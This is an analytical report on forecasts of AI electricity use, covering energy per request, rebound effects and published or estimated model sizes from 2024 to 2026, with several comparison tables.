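The energy figures come from small servers, and the researchers extrapolated from them to models too large for that equipment. For text models, the figures imply energy grows roughly as size to the power of 0.66, so tripling a model's size would only about double its energy use. But small models often leave a chip partly idle, making large models look more efficient by comparison than they did on Pronk and Zhao's chips, which were kept busy.

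### A forecast that includes growth in model size

The forecast by Chen and colleagues, two of whom are at the University of Helsinki, is the one that comes closest to Capgemini's treatment of size. They collected figures on the training energy of 26 models and fitted the formula

E = 0.000147 × P^0.878

where E is training energy in kilowatt-hours and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size raises its training energy by 84%. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation among the 26 models, or 76% when the researchers tested it on models they had held back.

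To estimate AI's worldwide energy use, they multiply the energy used to train one model by the number of frontier training runs in a year and adjust for better chips. They assume that inference uses 50 times as much energy as training, add 30% for data centre overheads, and multiply by 10 for energy used elsewhere in the AI "ecosystem". Each kilowatt-hour of training therefore adds 663 kilowatt-hours to the total.

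The four scenarios differ in three inputs. The size factors in the table cover five years, the period that reproduces the published totals.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in size | Size after five years | Yearly energy saving from better chips | Training runs per year | Energy in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | ×32 | 10% | 20 | 1,436 TWh |
| Moderate | 50% | ×7.6 | 20% | 12 | 134 TWh |
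| High Efficiency | 30% | ×3.7 | 30% | 8 | 24 TWh |
| Green AI | 20% | ×2.5 | 35% | 5 | 7 TWh |

In Chen and colleagues' most frugal scenario, models grow by 20% a year, the same rate as in Capgemini's "do nothing" scenarios. Capgemini's figure is for the average model in use, while Chen and colleagues consider frontier models, which could grow faster, but that explains only part of the difference between the two sets of scenarios. The published totals suggest that Chen and colleagues' forecast starts from a model with just under 2 trillion parameters. Their Baseline would then reach about 60 trillion in 2030, twice the 29 trillion that a training run of 10²⁹ operations implies at the Chinchilla ratio.

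Energy use in the Baseline is about 200 times as high as in the Green AI scenario. Faster growth in model size accounts for a factor of 9.4, slower progress in chips for 5, and more frequent training for 4. If only the growth in model size changed, the Moderate scenario's total would be about 50 TWh at the lowest growth rate and 470 TWh at the highest. When Chen and colleagues varied that scenario's ratio of inference to training and its ecosystem multiplier, the total ranged from 28 to 530 TWh. Those two assumptions affect the total more than model size does, and there is little evidence for either.

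The totals also fit poorly with current consumption. By the IEA's figures, AI-focused data centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. In the two most efficient scenarios, AI uses a small fraction of that in 2030, even after the tenfold ecosystem multiplier. Without the multiplier, even the Baseline comes to only 144 TWh in 2030, no more than the 2025 figure. One likely reason is that the model has no term for how many people use AI or how often, and ties inference to training at a fixed ratio, so inference can grow only if training does.

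A second version of the forecast is based on how many organisations train frontier models, how many models each releases and how often others retrain open models. It ranges from 1.4 to 1,413 TWh. Chen and colleagues call this version exploratory and say they did not calibrate its inputs.

The top of the forecast's range is a thousand times the bottom, which is too wide for planning power stations. The two ends are also a poor guide to what is likely, since each combines all the high assumptions or all the low ones. The forecast is more useful for deciding what planners should ask AI companies to disclose, starting with the ratio of inference to training, which the companies know and which changes the result a great deal. For the next two or three years, server orders give a much narrower range than any assumption about model size.

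### Energy per request in a busy data centre

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, estimated how much energy a request takes when a provider serves many users at once. They multiplied a server's power draw by the time it needs to produce an answer, added data centre overheads, and repeated the calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and overheads. The server has eight Nvidia H100 chips and runs at about 70% of its maximum power. The median answer is 300 tokens long.

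For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median request uses 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half of requests use between 0.16 and 0.60. Providers have disclosed similar figures. Altman gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT request, and Google measured 0.24 for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant.

The estimates for individual models show how loosely energy depends on size.

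| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Median energy per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 0.09 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 0.39 Wh |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 39 billion | 0.06 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 0.63 Wh |

The larger of the two dense Llama models has 5.8 times as many parameters as the smaller and uses 4.3 times as much energy. Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1 are mixtures of experts with nearly the same number of active parameters, but DeepSeek-R1 uses ten times as much energy. Mixtral uses about as much as a dense model with its number of active parameters would, while DeepSeek-R1 uses about as much as a dense model of its full size. A projection that converts size into energy could therefore be far off whether it counts active or total parameters.

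Oviedo and colleagues conclude that energy estimates based on conditions other than theirs are 4 to 20 times too high. One benchmark gives about 1 watt-hour for Llama 70B, eleven times their figure, because it processes requests one at a time instead of in batches. The IEA's 2025 estimate for Mixtral was about 20 times theirs for similar reasons.

Capgemini estimates that Llama 405B uses 17.3 watt-hours for a somewhat shorter answer, 44 times the Microsoft study's figure. Newer chips and 8-bit numbers explain part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from Capgemini's assumption that the chips handle only one request at a time. To reach 0.31 watt-hours per request, the server in the Microsoft study has to produce around 2,300 tokens per second across all its users, compared with 22 for Capgemini's single user. Capgemini's estimate for 2024 is therefore probably far too high.

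Microsoft runs data centres and gains from low estimates, just as Capgemini gains from high ones. Independent measurements agree with Microsoft's estimate, which is some reassurance. Two groups measured 0.21 watt-hours for Llama 405B, in one case after adjustment to 8-bit numbers, which is lower than Microsoft's estimate. But those measurements cover only the chips, not the rest of the server or the building.

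### A billion requests a day

The Microsoft team then looked at improvements that providers have begun to use or could adopt with the next generation of chips or models. Changes to the models themselves, such as distillation and quantization, could cut energy per request by a factor of 1.5 to 10. Better serving software, including systems that send easy questions to small models, could cut it by a factor of 1.5 to 5, and better chips and cooling by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. These gains overlap, so the team did not multiply the highest values together. Moderate gains in all three areas would together cut energy per request by a factor of 8 to 20.

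The largest of these gains comes from the models, and Capgemini's "do nothing" cases leave out exactly that part.

Oviedo and colleagues calculated the total energy use for a billion requests a day. ChatGPT alone was receiving 2.5 billion a day by July 2025.

| Requests | Energy per day | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of ordinary length | 0.7 GWh | 0.27 TWh |
| 10% long | 1.7 GWh | 0.62 TWh |
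| 10% long, with efficiency gains | 0.8 GWh | 0.29 TWh |

A long request, the kind that reasoning models and agents produce, has a median answer of 5,000 tokens and uses 3.9 watt-hours. If a tenth of requests are long, total energy use more than doubles, and those requests account for about 60% of it. The efficiency gains in the last row nearly cancel this increase, though they are only 1.5- to 3-fold, much less than the 8- to 20-fold gains the team thinks possible.

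A billion requests at 0.31 watt-hours each would use 0.31 GWh. The published total is more than twice that because a few very long answers pull the mean well above the median, and because the team added 31% for networks, spare capacity and uneven demand over the day.

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* is mainly about this problem. In it, Garland and Heneghan modelled Australian universities and found that multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts people type misses 70% of the electricity at present and 93% in their scenario for 2030. Their model includes both the skewed average and the extra calls that an agent makes to a language model after a single prompt. The Microsoft totals count each of those calls as a separate request, so a billion requests may represent far fewer than a billion prompts.

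Even so, text chat accounts for a small share of data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that 10 billion requests a day, at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. If the models tripled in size and energy use rose in proportion, the figure would be 11 TWh. The IEA infers that companies are planning most of their new capacity for other work, such as training, video and agents, and notes that they have not said how they will divide it.

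### Failed forecasts and the rebound effect

Oviedo and colleagues argue that forecasts of computing's energy use have repeatedly been too high because they ignored gains in efficiency. They cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of US electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. They also cite a 2015 projection that data centres would use 8,000 TWh a year by 2030, over a quarter of the world's electricity. They put the current estimate at 600 to 800 TWh.

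Two well-known failures don't prove that every high forecast will fail. The IEA now expects 950 TWh in 2030, which is above the Microsoft team's range but less than an eighth of the 2015 projection. Efficiency gains kept total consumption nearly steady in the early 2010s, but they no longer do. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

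Part of the explanation may be the rebound effect. When a service becomes more efficient, it becomes cheaper, so people use more of it, and the extra use cancels some of the energy saved. If the extra use outweighs the saving, economists call this the Jevons paradox. Oviedo and colleagues concede that efficiency gains do not guarantee lower total energy use, and they mention larger models as one way providers might use the gains.

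Whether total use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that energy per request falls by a factor of k, that the price falls equally far, and that each 1% cut in price raises use by about e%. Total energy then changes by a factor of

k^(e − 1)

If efficiency improves eightfold, total energy falls by 65% with e = 0.5, stays the same with e = 1, and rises 2.8-fold with e = 1.5. Electricity is only part of what a request costs, so the real response to an energy saving should be weaker than in these examples. The rise in 2025 doesn't show that e is above 1, because AI also became more capable and people would have used it more even at a constant price.

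The rebound effect weakens the claim that efficiency will keep AI's total energy use down, but it does not support the no-efficiency baseline, and in one respect it makes that baseline less plausible. If providers kept building larger models without making them cheaper to run, prices would stay higher and people would use AI less. Capgemini's high-adoption scenario nevertheless combines the largest models with the fastest growth in use.

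Providers also have little reason to hold back on efficiency. Research cited by the IEA found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would be a reduction of about 500-fold over six years. Google reported a 33-fold cut in energy per Gemini request in one year, with no policy requiring it. A scenario without such gains can be used as a stress test or to measure how much efficiency contributes. But if a company or government counts its savings against that baseline, it will take credit for improvements that competition would have brought anyway.

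Scenarios would be more consistent if they paired fast adoption with large efficiency gains and slow adoption with small ones. Two of Capgemini's five scenarios do this. With the corrected figures, energy use in 2030 is 5.5 times the 2024 level in one and 17 times in the other, a much narrower range than the 1.3 to 24 times across all five.

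## 2025 and 2026: published and estimated sizes against the projections

In January 2025, the Capgemini team assumed that the average model would triple in size by 2030. The leading open models have since grown far faster than that. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 4.2 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and 2.8 times as many active ones. The largest closed models have probably grown too, but their developers rarely publish sizes, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. The assumption concerns the average size of the models in use, which is harder to observe than the sizes of the leading open or closed models.

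### Sizes that developers have disclosed

Most of the figures in the table come from the developers. Moonshot AI gives its models' sizes in a technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and a model card, *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team publish similar cards. For Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba (2026) announced the total parameter count and Quartz (2026) reported the active count. The Grok figures are totals that Elon Musk announced.

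| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion | – |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
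| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | probably 1.5 trillion | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |

The size given for Grok 4.5 is inferred from an announcement by Musk. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports him saying that a foundation model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training and would come out within weeks. Grok 4.5, whose launch Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered on 8 July, is probably built on that model. The Grok model in production before it had 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth of Grok 4's total. Musk had told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and launch in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. But in July Axios described the smaller Grok 4.5 as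 the company's smartest model yet, so announced plans are weak evidence of what companies will release.

Until the spring of 2026, open models grew mainly in inactive parameters, those not used to process a given token. Kimi K2 had 49% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 14% fewer active ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro had 2.4 times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and 1.3 times as many active ones. That changed in the summer with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 times the total parameters of Kimi K2 and 3.25 times the active ones, so computation per token more than tripled in a year.

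Sizes also rise in jumps. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek's V3.1, V3.2 and R1 all kept the design of V3, so the company's largest model stayed the same size for 16 months and then more than doubled. A yearly growth rate calculated from two releases depends heavily on whether the second came just before or just after a jump.

As with DeepSeek-V3, the number of experts is a poor guide to the number of active parameters. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, lists 896 experts for Kimi K3, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. That fraction of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters is 50 billion, less than half the 104 billion active parameters listed on the model card.

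The memory needed to store models has grown less than their parameter counts, because developers now store each parameter in fewer bits. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's experts at 4 bits per parameter, and SemiAnalysis lists a 4-bit format for Kimi K3. If all of K3's parameters were stored at 4 bits, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, about twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits and roughly as much as V3 at 16. These developers have already given up the 16-bit format that Capgemini assumes until 2030 in its "do nothing" scenarios.

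### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Mythos 5

The usual figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 10 trillion parameters. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6! Rumored to Have 10 Trillion Parameters, Forced August Release* (2026) traces it to leaks and cites the X account ChrisGPT. The account also said the model would come out in August, but OpenAI released it in September.

A day later the figure appeared on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, in *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* ("A 10-trillion-parameter model is bound to be caged"), which calls it a rumour. The article also puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at nearly 8 trillion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 3 to 5 trillion, citing "estimates" without a method. These numbers are weak evidence because the article attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI in one passage, gives Qwen 3.8 as 3.5 trillion parameters when Alibaba had announced 2.4 trillion eight days earlier,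 and says near the end that Astra has not yet reached 10 trillion.

TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor research firm, estimates Mythos 5 at 10 trillion parameters. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) mentions only estimates of "trillions of parameters" for Mythos and the related model Fable.

OpenAI could easily have trained a model with 10 trillion parameters, based on the available compute estimates. TMTPost's example is a mixture of experts with 10 trillion total and 1 trillion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The remaining compute could have gone into more data, more active parameters or reinforcement learning. The compute estimates are therefore consistent with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters, but equally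 consistent with 3 trillion or 20 trillion.

A total of 10 trillion parameters would not be a record. According to TMTPost, Alibaba's M6 reached that count in November 2021, after ten days of training on 512 chips and with 1% of the energy used to train GPT-3. M6 was an extremely sparse research model, less capable than today's small open models.

### Inferring size from price and speed

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate the size of a closed model. The older one, which Erdil used for GPT-4o, relies on the model's price and speed. Unless a provider sells at a loss, its cost per token is no higher than its price, and that cost depends on how many parameters the chips must read and multiply. Speed adds a second constraint, because a chip can read parameters from memory only at a limited rate.

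Estimating a model's size from these constraints requires guessing which chips the provider uses, how many requests the chips handle at once, how many bits each parameter takes and how large the profit margin is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

Mixture-of-experts models make total size even harder to estimate. Price and speed mostly reflect active parameters, so the estimator must also guess the ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is 18 for DeepSeek-V3, 33 for V4-Pro, and only 6 for Llama 4 Scout. Someone who knew a model's active count exactly could still be wrong about its total by a factor of two or more.

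### Inferring size from factual recall

The second method measures how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can solve a maths problem by reasoning, but it can't derive the year a small museum opened unless it has stored that fact. In experiments that Li cites, models stored about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model that recalls more rare facts should have more parameters.

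The testing company Artificial Analysis saw this pattern in its Omniscience benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. It reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that larger models tend to answer more questions correctly. Grok 4 came first, and the company suggested that the model, with 3 trillion parameters, might be larger than GPT-5 and other closed models.

That inference is shaky, though. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy of 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5, after rounding, and 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The test also tells models to answer only when they are confident, and some follow this instruction more closely than others. Of the questions each model did not get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% and Claude 4.1 Opus to 48%. A cautious model may decline questions it could have answered correctly, which would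 make it look smaller than it is.

Li, who works at the start-up Pine AI, turned the idea into a formula. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and Li kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Li ran it on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line between accuracy and the logarithm of size. On that line, each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. To estimate a closed model's size, Li uses the line to convert its accuracy into a parameter count.

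| Model | Correct answers | Estimated size | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The estimates refer to total parameters, which predict the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do. When Li left each open model out of the fit in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the real size and 86% were within a factor of three. Some were much further off, such as 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, a sixth of its real size, and 490 billion for a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia.

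Musk's figure for Grok 4 provides a rare check on size estimates for closed models. Li's estimate of 2.0 trillion parameters is a third lower, which is good for this method.

Because the line's slope is shallow, one percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by 16%, and refusals can lower a model's score by far more than one point. Li's estimates for Claude Opus, based on scores without reasoning, fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to a growing tendency to refuse and treats these figures as lower bounds. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall depends on how often a topic appears in the training data as well as on model size. A model trained on more text about obscure subjects would therefore seem larger than it is.

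Li's estimates also depend on the scoring method. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, twice the present figure. After two outside reviewers found that the scoring did not match its description, Li posted alternatives on the forum LessWrong under the name bojieli. Three scoring methods, all fitted to mixture-of-experts models, gave GPT-5.5 2.6, 4.2 and 7.8 trillion parameters. Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and now publishes ranges. Above 1 trillion parameters, the ranges are too narrow, because there were very few open models of that size to fit the line to.

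Li has no estimate for Mythos 5. Artificial Analysis describes Claude Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model. The interval for Fable 5 is wide enough to include both published guesses for Mythos, 8 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, as well as sizes below that of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Omdia's finding of 5% a year

In April 2026 the market research firm Omdia reported that frontier models have hardly grown in five years. According to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, parameter counts grew by more than a factor of 100 between 2019 and 2021 but only about 5% a year afterwards. Over the same period, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters have been replacing those with around 100 million in the "small" category, a rise of about a hundredfold. Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown in frontier models to AI agents, which get part of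 their performance from using tools.

Much of the apparent conflict between Omdia's 5% annual growth and an open model four times the size of DeepSeek-V3 19 months later comes from different starting points. Growth of 5% a year for five years multiplies size by 1.28. Google's Switch Transformer had about 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021, so the same growth gives about 2 trillion in 2026, a reasonable figure for a large model. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model of 2021, gives less than 700 billion, which Kimi K2 had already passed. Omdia's trend therefore makes most sense if its 2021 level already included very large mixture-of-experts models.

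The table shows how much the choice matters. The growth rates are calculated from published or rumoured total sizes and are not Omdia's.

| Starting model | Later model | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| M6, 10 trillion (November 2021) | GPT-6 Astra, 10 trillion if the rumour is right | 0% |
| Switch Transformer, about 1.6 trillion (January 2021) | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 11% |
| GPT-4, about 1.8 trillion (March 2023) | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 14% |
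| Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion (October 2021) | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 42% |
| GPT-4, about 1.8 trillion (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra, 10 trillion if the rumour is right | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 163% |

The last row starts in 2024, when the leading models had become smaller, so part of its growth is a recovery. A trend that starts in 2021, before that decline, is nearly flat.

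Two of the rows depend on a leaked size for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, which nobody outside OpenAI can confirm. Based on GPT-4's score of 68.6%, Li's line gives only about 620 billion. With that figure, growth from GPT-4 to Kimi K3 would be 57% a year instead of 14%. The leaked size is probably closer to the truth, since Li's method often misses by a factor of three.

Timing also explains some of the difference. Cyprus Mail covered Omdia's report on 27 April 2026, three days after DeepSeek released V4-Pro. V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion parameters, only about as many as Switch Transformer, though The Decoder called it the largest open model available at the time. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max came out three months later. Omdia's 5% fairly described total parameters from 2021 to early 2026 but would have been a poor forecast for even the next few months.

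### The record against the projections

The four growth rates differ in what they measure as well as in size.

| Projection | What it describes | Over six years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia's trend, continued | Frontier models, parameter count | ×1.3 | ×1.1 |
| Capgemini, "do nothing" | Average model | ×3 | ×1.4 |
| Doubling every two years | Average model | ×8 | ×2 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | Frontier models, active parameters | ×80 to ×125 | ×4.3 to ×5 |

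Nearly two of the six years have passed, and the next table shows how open models have changed.

| From | To | Months | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 | 24 | ×6.9 | ×0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 | 19 | ×4.2 | ×2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | ×2.4 | ×1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 16 | ×0.42 | ×0.35 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | 12 | ×2.8 | ×3.3 |

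The total parameter counts of the leading open models have already grown by more than the threefold increase Capgemini expected of the average model by 2030. Growth in active parameters depends on the starting model. Kimi K3 is seven times as large as Llama 3.1 405B but uses only a quarter as many parameters per token, because Llama is dense. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, which was already a mixture of experts, Kimi K3 uses nearly three times as many.

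Omdia's rate of 5% a year can fairly be compared with growth in the total size of the largest models, which has been much faster since early 2026. Compute-optimal scaling should be tested against active parameters, because training compute depends on them. GPT-6 Astra had about 25 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters it should have five times as many active parameters, or about 2 trillion. If the largest rumoured total, 10 trillion parameters, is right and the active share is the same as Kimi K3's, GPT-6 Astra has only about 370 billion active parameters. That is slightly fewer than Llama, so even the largest rumoured total is not evidence that active parameters have grown with compute.

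The active parameter counts of Moonshot's models grew faster than the compute-optimal rate, which is slightly more than a doubling each year. But Moonshot started with far fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, and one year's growth at a company that is catching up is weak evidence of how fast frontier models are growing.

For closed models, the least bad comparison uses the same method to estimate both sizes. On Li's line, the 65.4% score of GPT-4o, from May 2024, corresponds to about 390 billion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5, tested about two years later, is 4.7 trillion, twelve times as many. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about five, so the real growth might be anywhere from just over twofold to sixtyfold. Almost all of that range is faster than doubling every two years. Differences in how readily the two models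 refuse to answer could widen the range further.

None of these comparisons tests Capgemini's factor, which refers to an average. Comparing whole families of models comes closer. The study took its three size classes from the Llama 3.1 models, which average 161 billion parameters. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models make a similar set: the Max model, a version with 27 billion parameters, and Flash Next, which Vultr, a cloud company, lists with 125 billion total and 6 billion active parameters. Their average total is 851 billion, 5.3 times that of the Llamas. If the 27-billion model is dense, their average active count is 43 billion, almost three quarters lower than the Llamas' average. The middle model grew from 70 to 125 billion total parameters, a factor of 1.8. Two families are a tiny sample, but they show that the average can rise or fall depending on whether one counts total or active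 parameters.

Usage could lower the average further. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that few teams can run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, and many may not need to. Willison (2026) notes that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 scores 52 on Artificial Analysis's general index, one point behind an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters. But benchmarks like this index measure only part of what customers want, and a small model will store fewer facts.

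DeepSeek's customers had a similar choice in April 2026. V4-Flash is smaller than V3, but according to its model card, its reasoning is comparable to V4-Pro's when it is given more thinking tokens. Suppose that all use of V3 moved to one of these two models. Weighted by use, the average total parameter count would rise if Pro received more than 29% of use, and the average active count would rise if it received more than two thirds. For the averages to grow at Capgemini's rate of 20% a year, Pro would need 44% of use for total parameters and 95% for active parameters.

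## Why providers build larger models, as of 2026

Desroches and colleagues attribute the growth in their "do nothing" scenarios to providers putting performance first and building ever larger models in a race towards AGI. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this. Larger models retain more facts, learn more from scarce text and improve more with reinforcement learning, and some developers openly compete to build the largest. Most of these are reasons to train a very large model, but a provider can do that and still answer most requests with a smaller one. The scenarios' energy figures depend on the models that answer requests.

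### Higher scores and higher prices

An agent that fails halfway through a long programming job may waste all its work so far, so some customers will pay much more for a slightly more reliable model. Test results that Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3 suggest that the best models lead by the most on such jobs. The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Li estimated the sizes of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from their factual recall, and these estimates can be wrong by a factor of three.

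| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion | about 4.7 trillion |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | 13 | 42 | 14 |

K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 2 points on the science questions and by 29 on the long jobs. Size can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5.5 is probably larger than K3 and scores about the same as GLM-5.2 on the long jobs.

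Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, the same price Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. So customers will still pay 2024 prices, but only for performance close to the current best.

A provider's lead does not last long. In October 2026, the best open model for cybersecurity was 6 to 7 months behind the closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Fast imitation reduces what a provider can earn from each large model. It also means that a provider will soon be unable to charge extra for its best model if it stops improving it.

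Providers can also improve a model without making it larger. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, and Li found that the Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about 1 percentage point higher on factual questions than the standard versions. GPT-5.4 Pro was an exception, with a gain of 5.5 points. One would expect the small gains if the Pro versions have about the same number of parameters but spend longer reasoning. Some of the highest-paying customers are therefore probably buying more tokens rather than more parameters.

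A large model can be worth building even if few customers can afford it, because providers also use their best models themselves. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month.

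### Facts take up parameters

Developers keep finding ways to fit the same reasoning ability into fewer parameters. Li cites one estimate, the "Densing Law", that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months. At that pace, a new model could match one ten times its size from about a year earlier.

Li argues that facts are less compressible than reasoning because a model has to store each one. If facts became as compressible as reasoning, models of a given size would gain about 15 percentage points a year on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

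Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for stored facts. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 points. Most of the gain came on questions of medium difficulty, where reasoning may help a model retrieve facts it has already stored. There was no gain on the most obscure questions.

A provider can add this knowledge without using more parameters per token. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in Li's scores, compared with 41% for active parameters.

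But knowledge increases slowly with model size. On Li's line, tripling a model's size adds 7.6 points, and for the most obscure questions even a tenfold increase adds only about 2. A model can also look facts up, as 39% of the generative applications in Capgemini's fictional company already do, and these applications benefit less from a larger memory. However, the model has to process the text it finds, and it may fail to search when there is something relevant to find.

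### Extra experts for little extra computation

Mixture-of-experts designs let developers add parameters with little extra computation. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and compared the compute that dense and mixture-of-experts models needed to reach the same loss. The advantage of the mixture-of-experts models grew as they activated a smaller share of their experts. It also grew with the compute budget, so the largest developers should benefit most.

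To check their formula, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same trillion tokens:

| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.1 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Active parameters | 6.1 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Training compute | 1 | less than 1/7 |

The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss than the dense model and did slightly better on benchmarks. It is 2.9 times as large, almost exactly the growth that Capgemini assumes by 2030, but it uses about a seventh of the computation per token. A provider that moves from a dense model to a mixture of experts can therefore increase model size while reducing energy use.

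A provider can make that move only once. After that, the question is how sparse a mixture can become, and Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied this at Amazon. They define sparsity as the share of a model's parameters that stay idle for each token:

S = 1 − active parameters ÷ total parameters

A scaling law fitted to mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion total parameters predicts that loss falls as sparsity rises. This held for every compute budget examined, up to the highest sparsity tested, 98.5%. A developer who counted only arithmetic operations would therefore keep adding experts that are inactive for most tokens.

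However, developers pay for chips by the hour, and very sparse models use chips inefficiently. Tokens must be sent to the chips that hold their experts, and each expert processes only a small batch at a time. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per operation as the densest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that choosing among more experts and reading their parameters from memory also add time.

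In one of the Amazon team's examples, a developer has 32 Nvidia B200 chips for five days. At sparsities above 96%, the chips could not finish the planned computation in that time. The lowest loss came at an intermediate sparsity, not at 98.5%.

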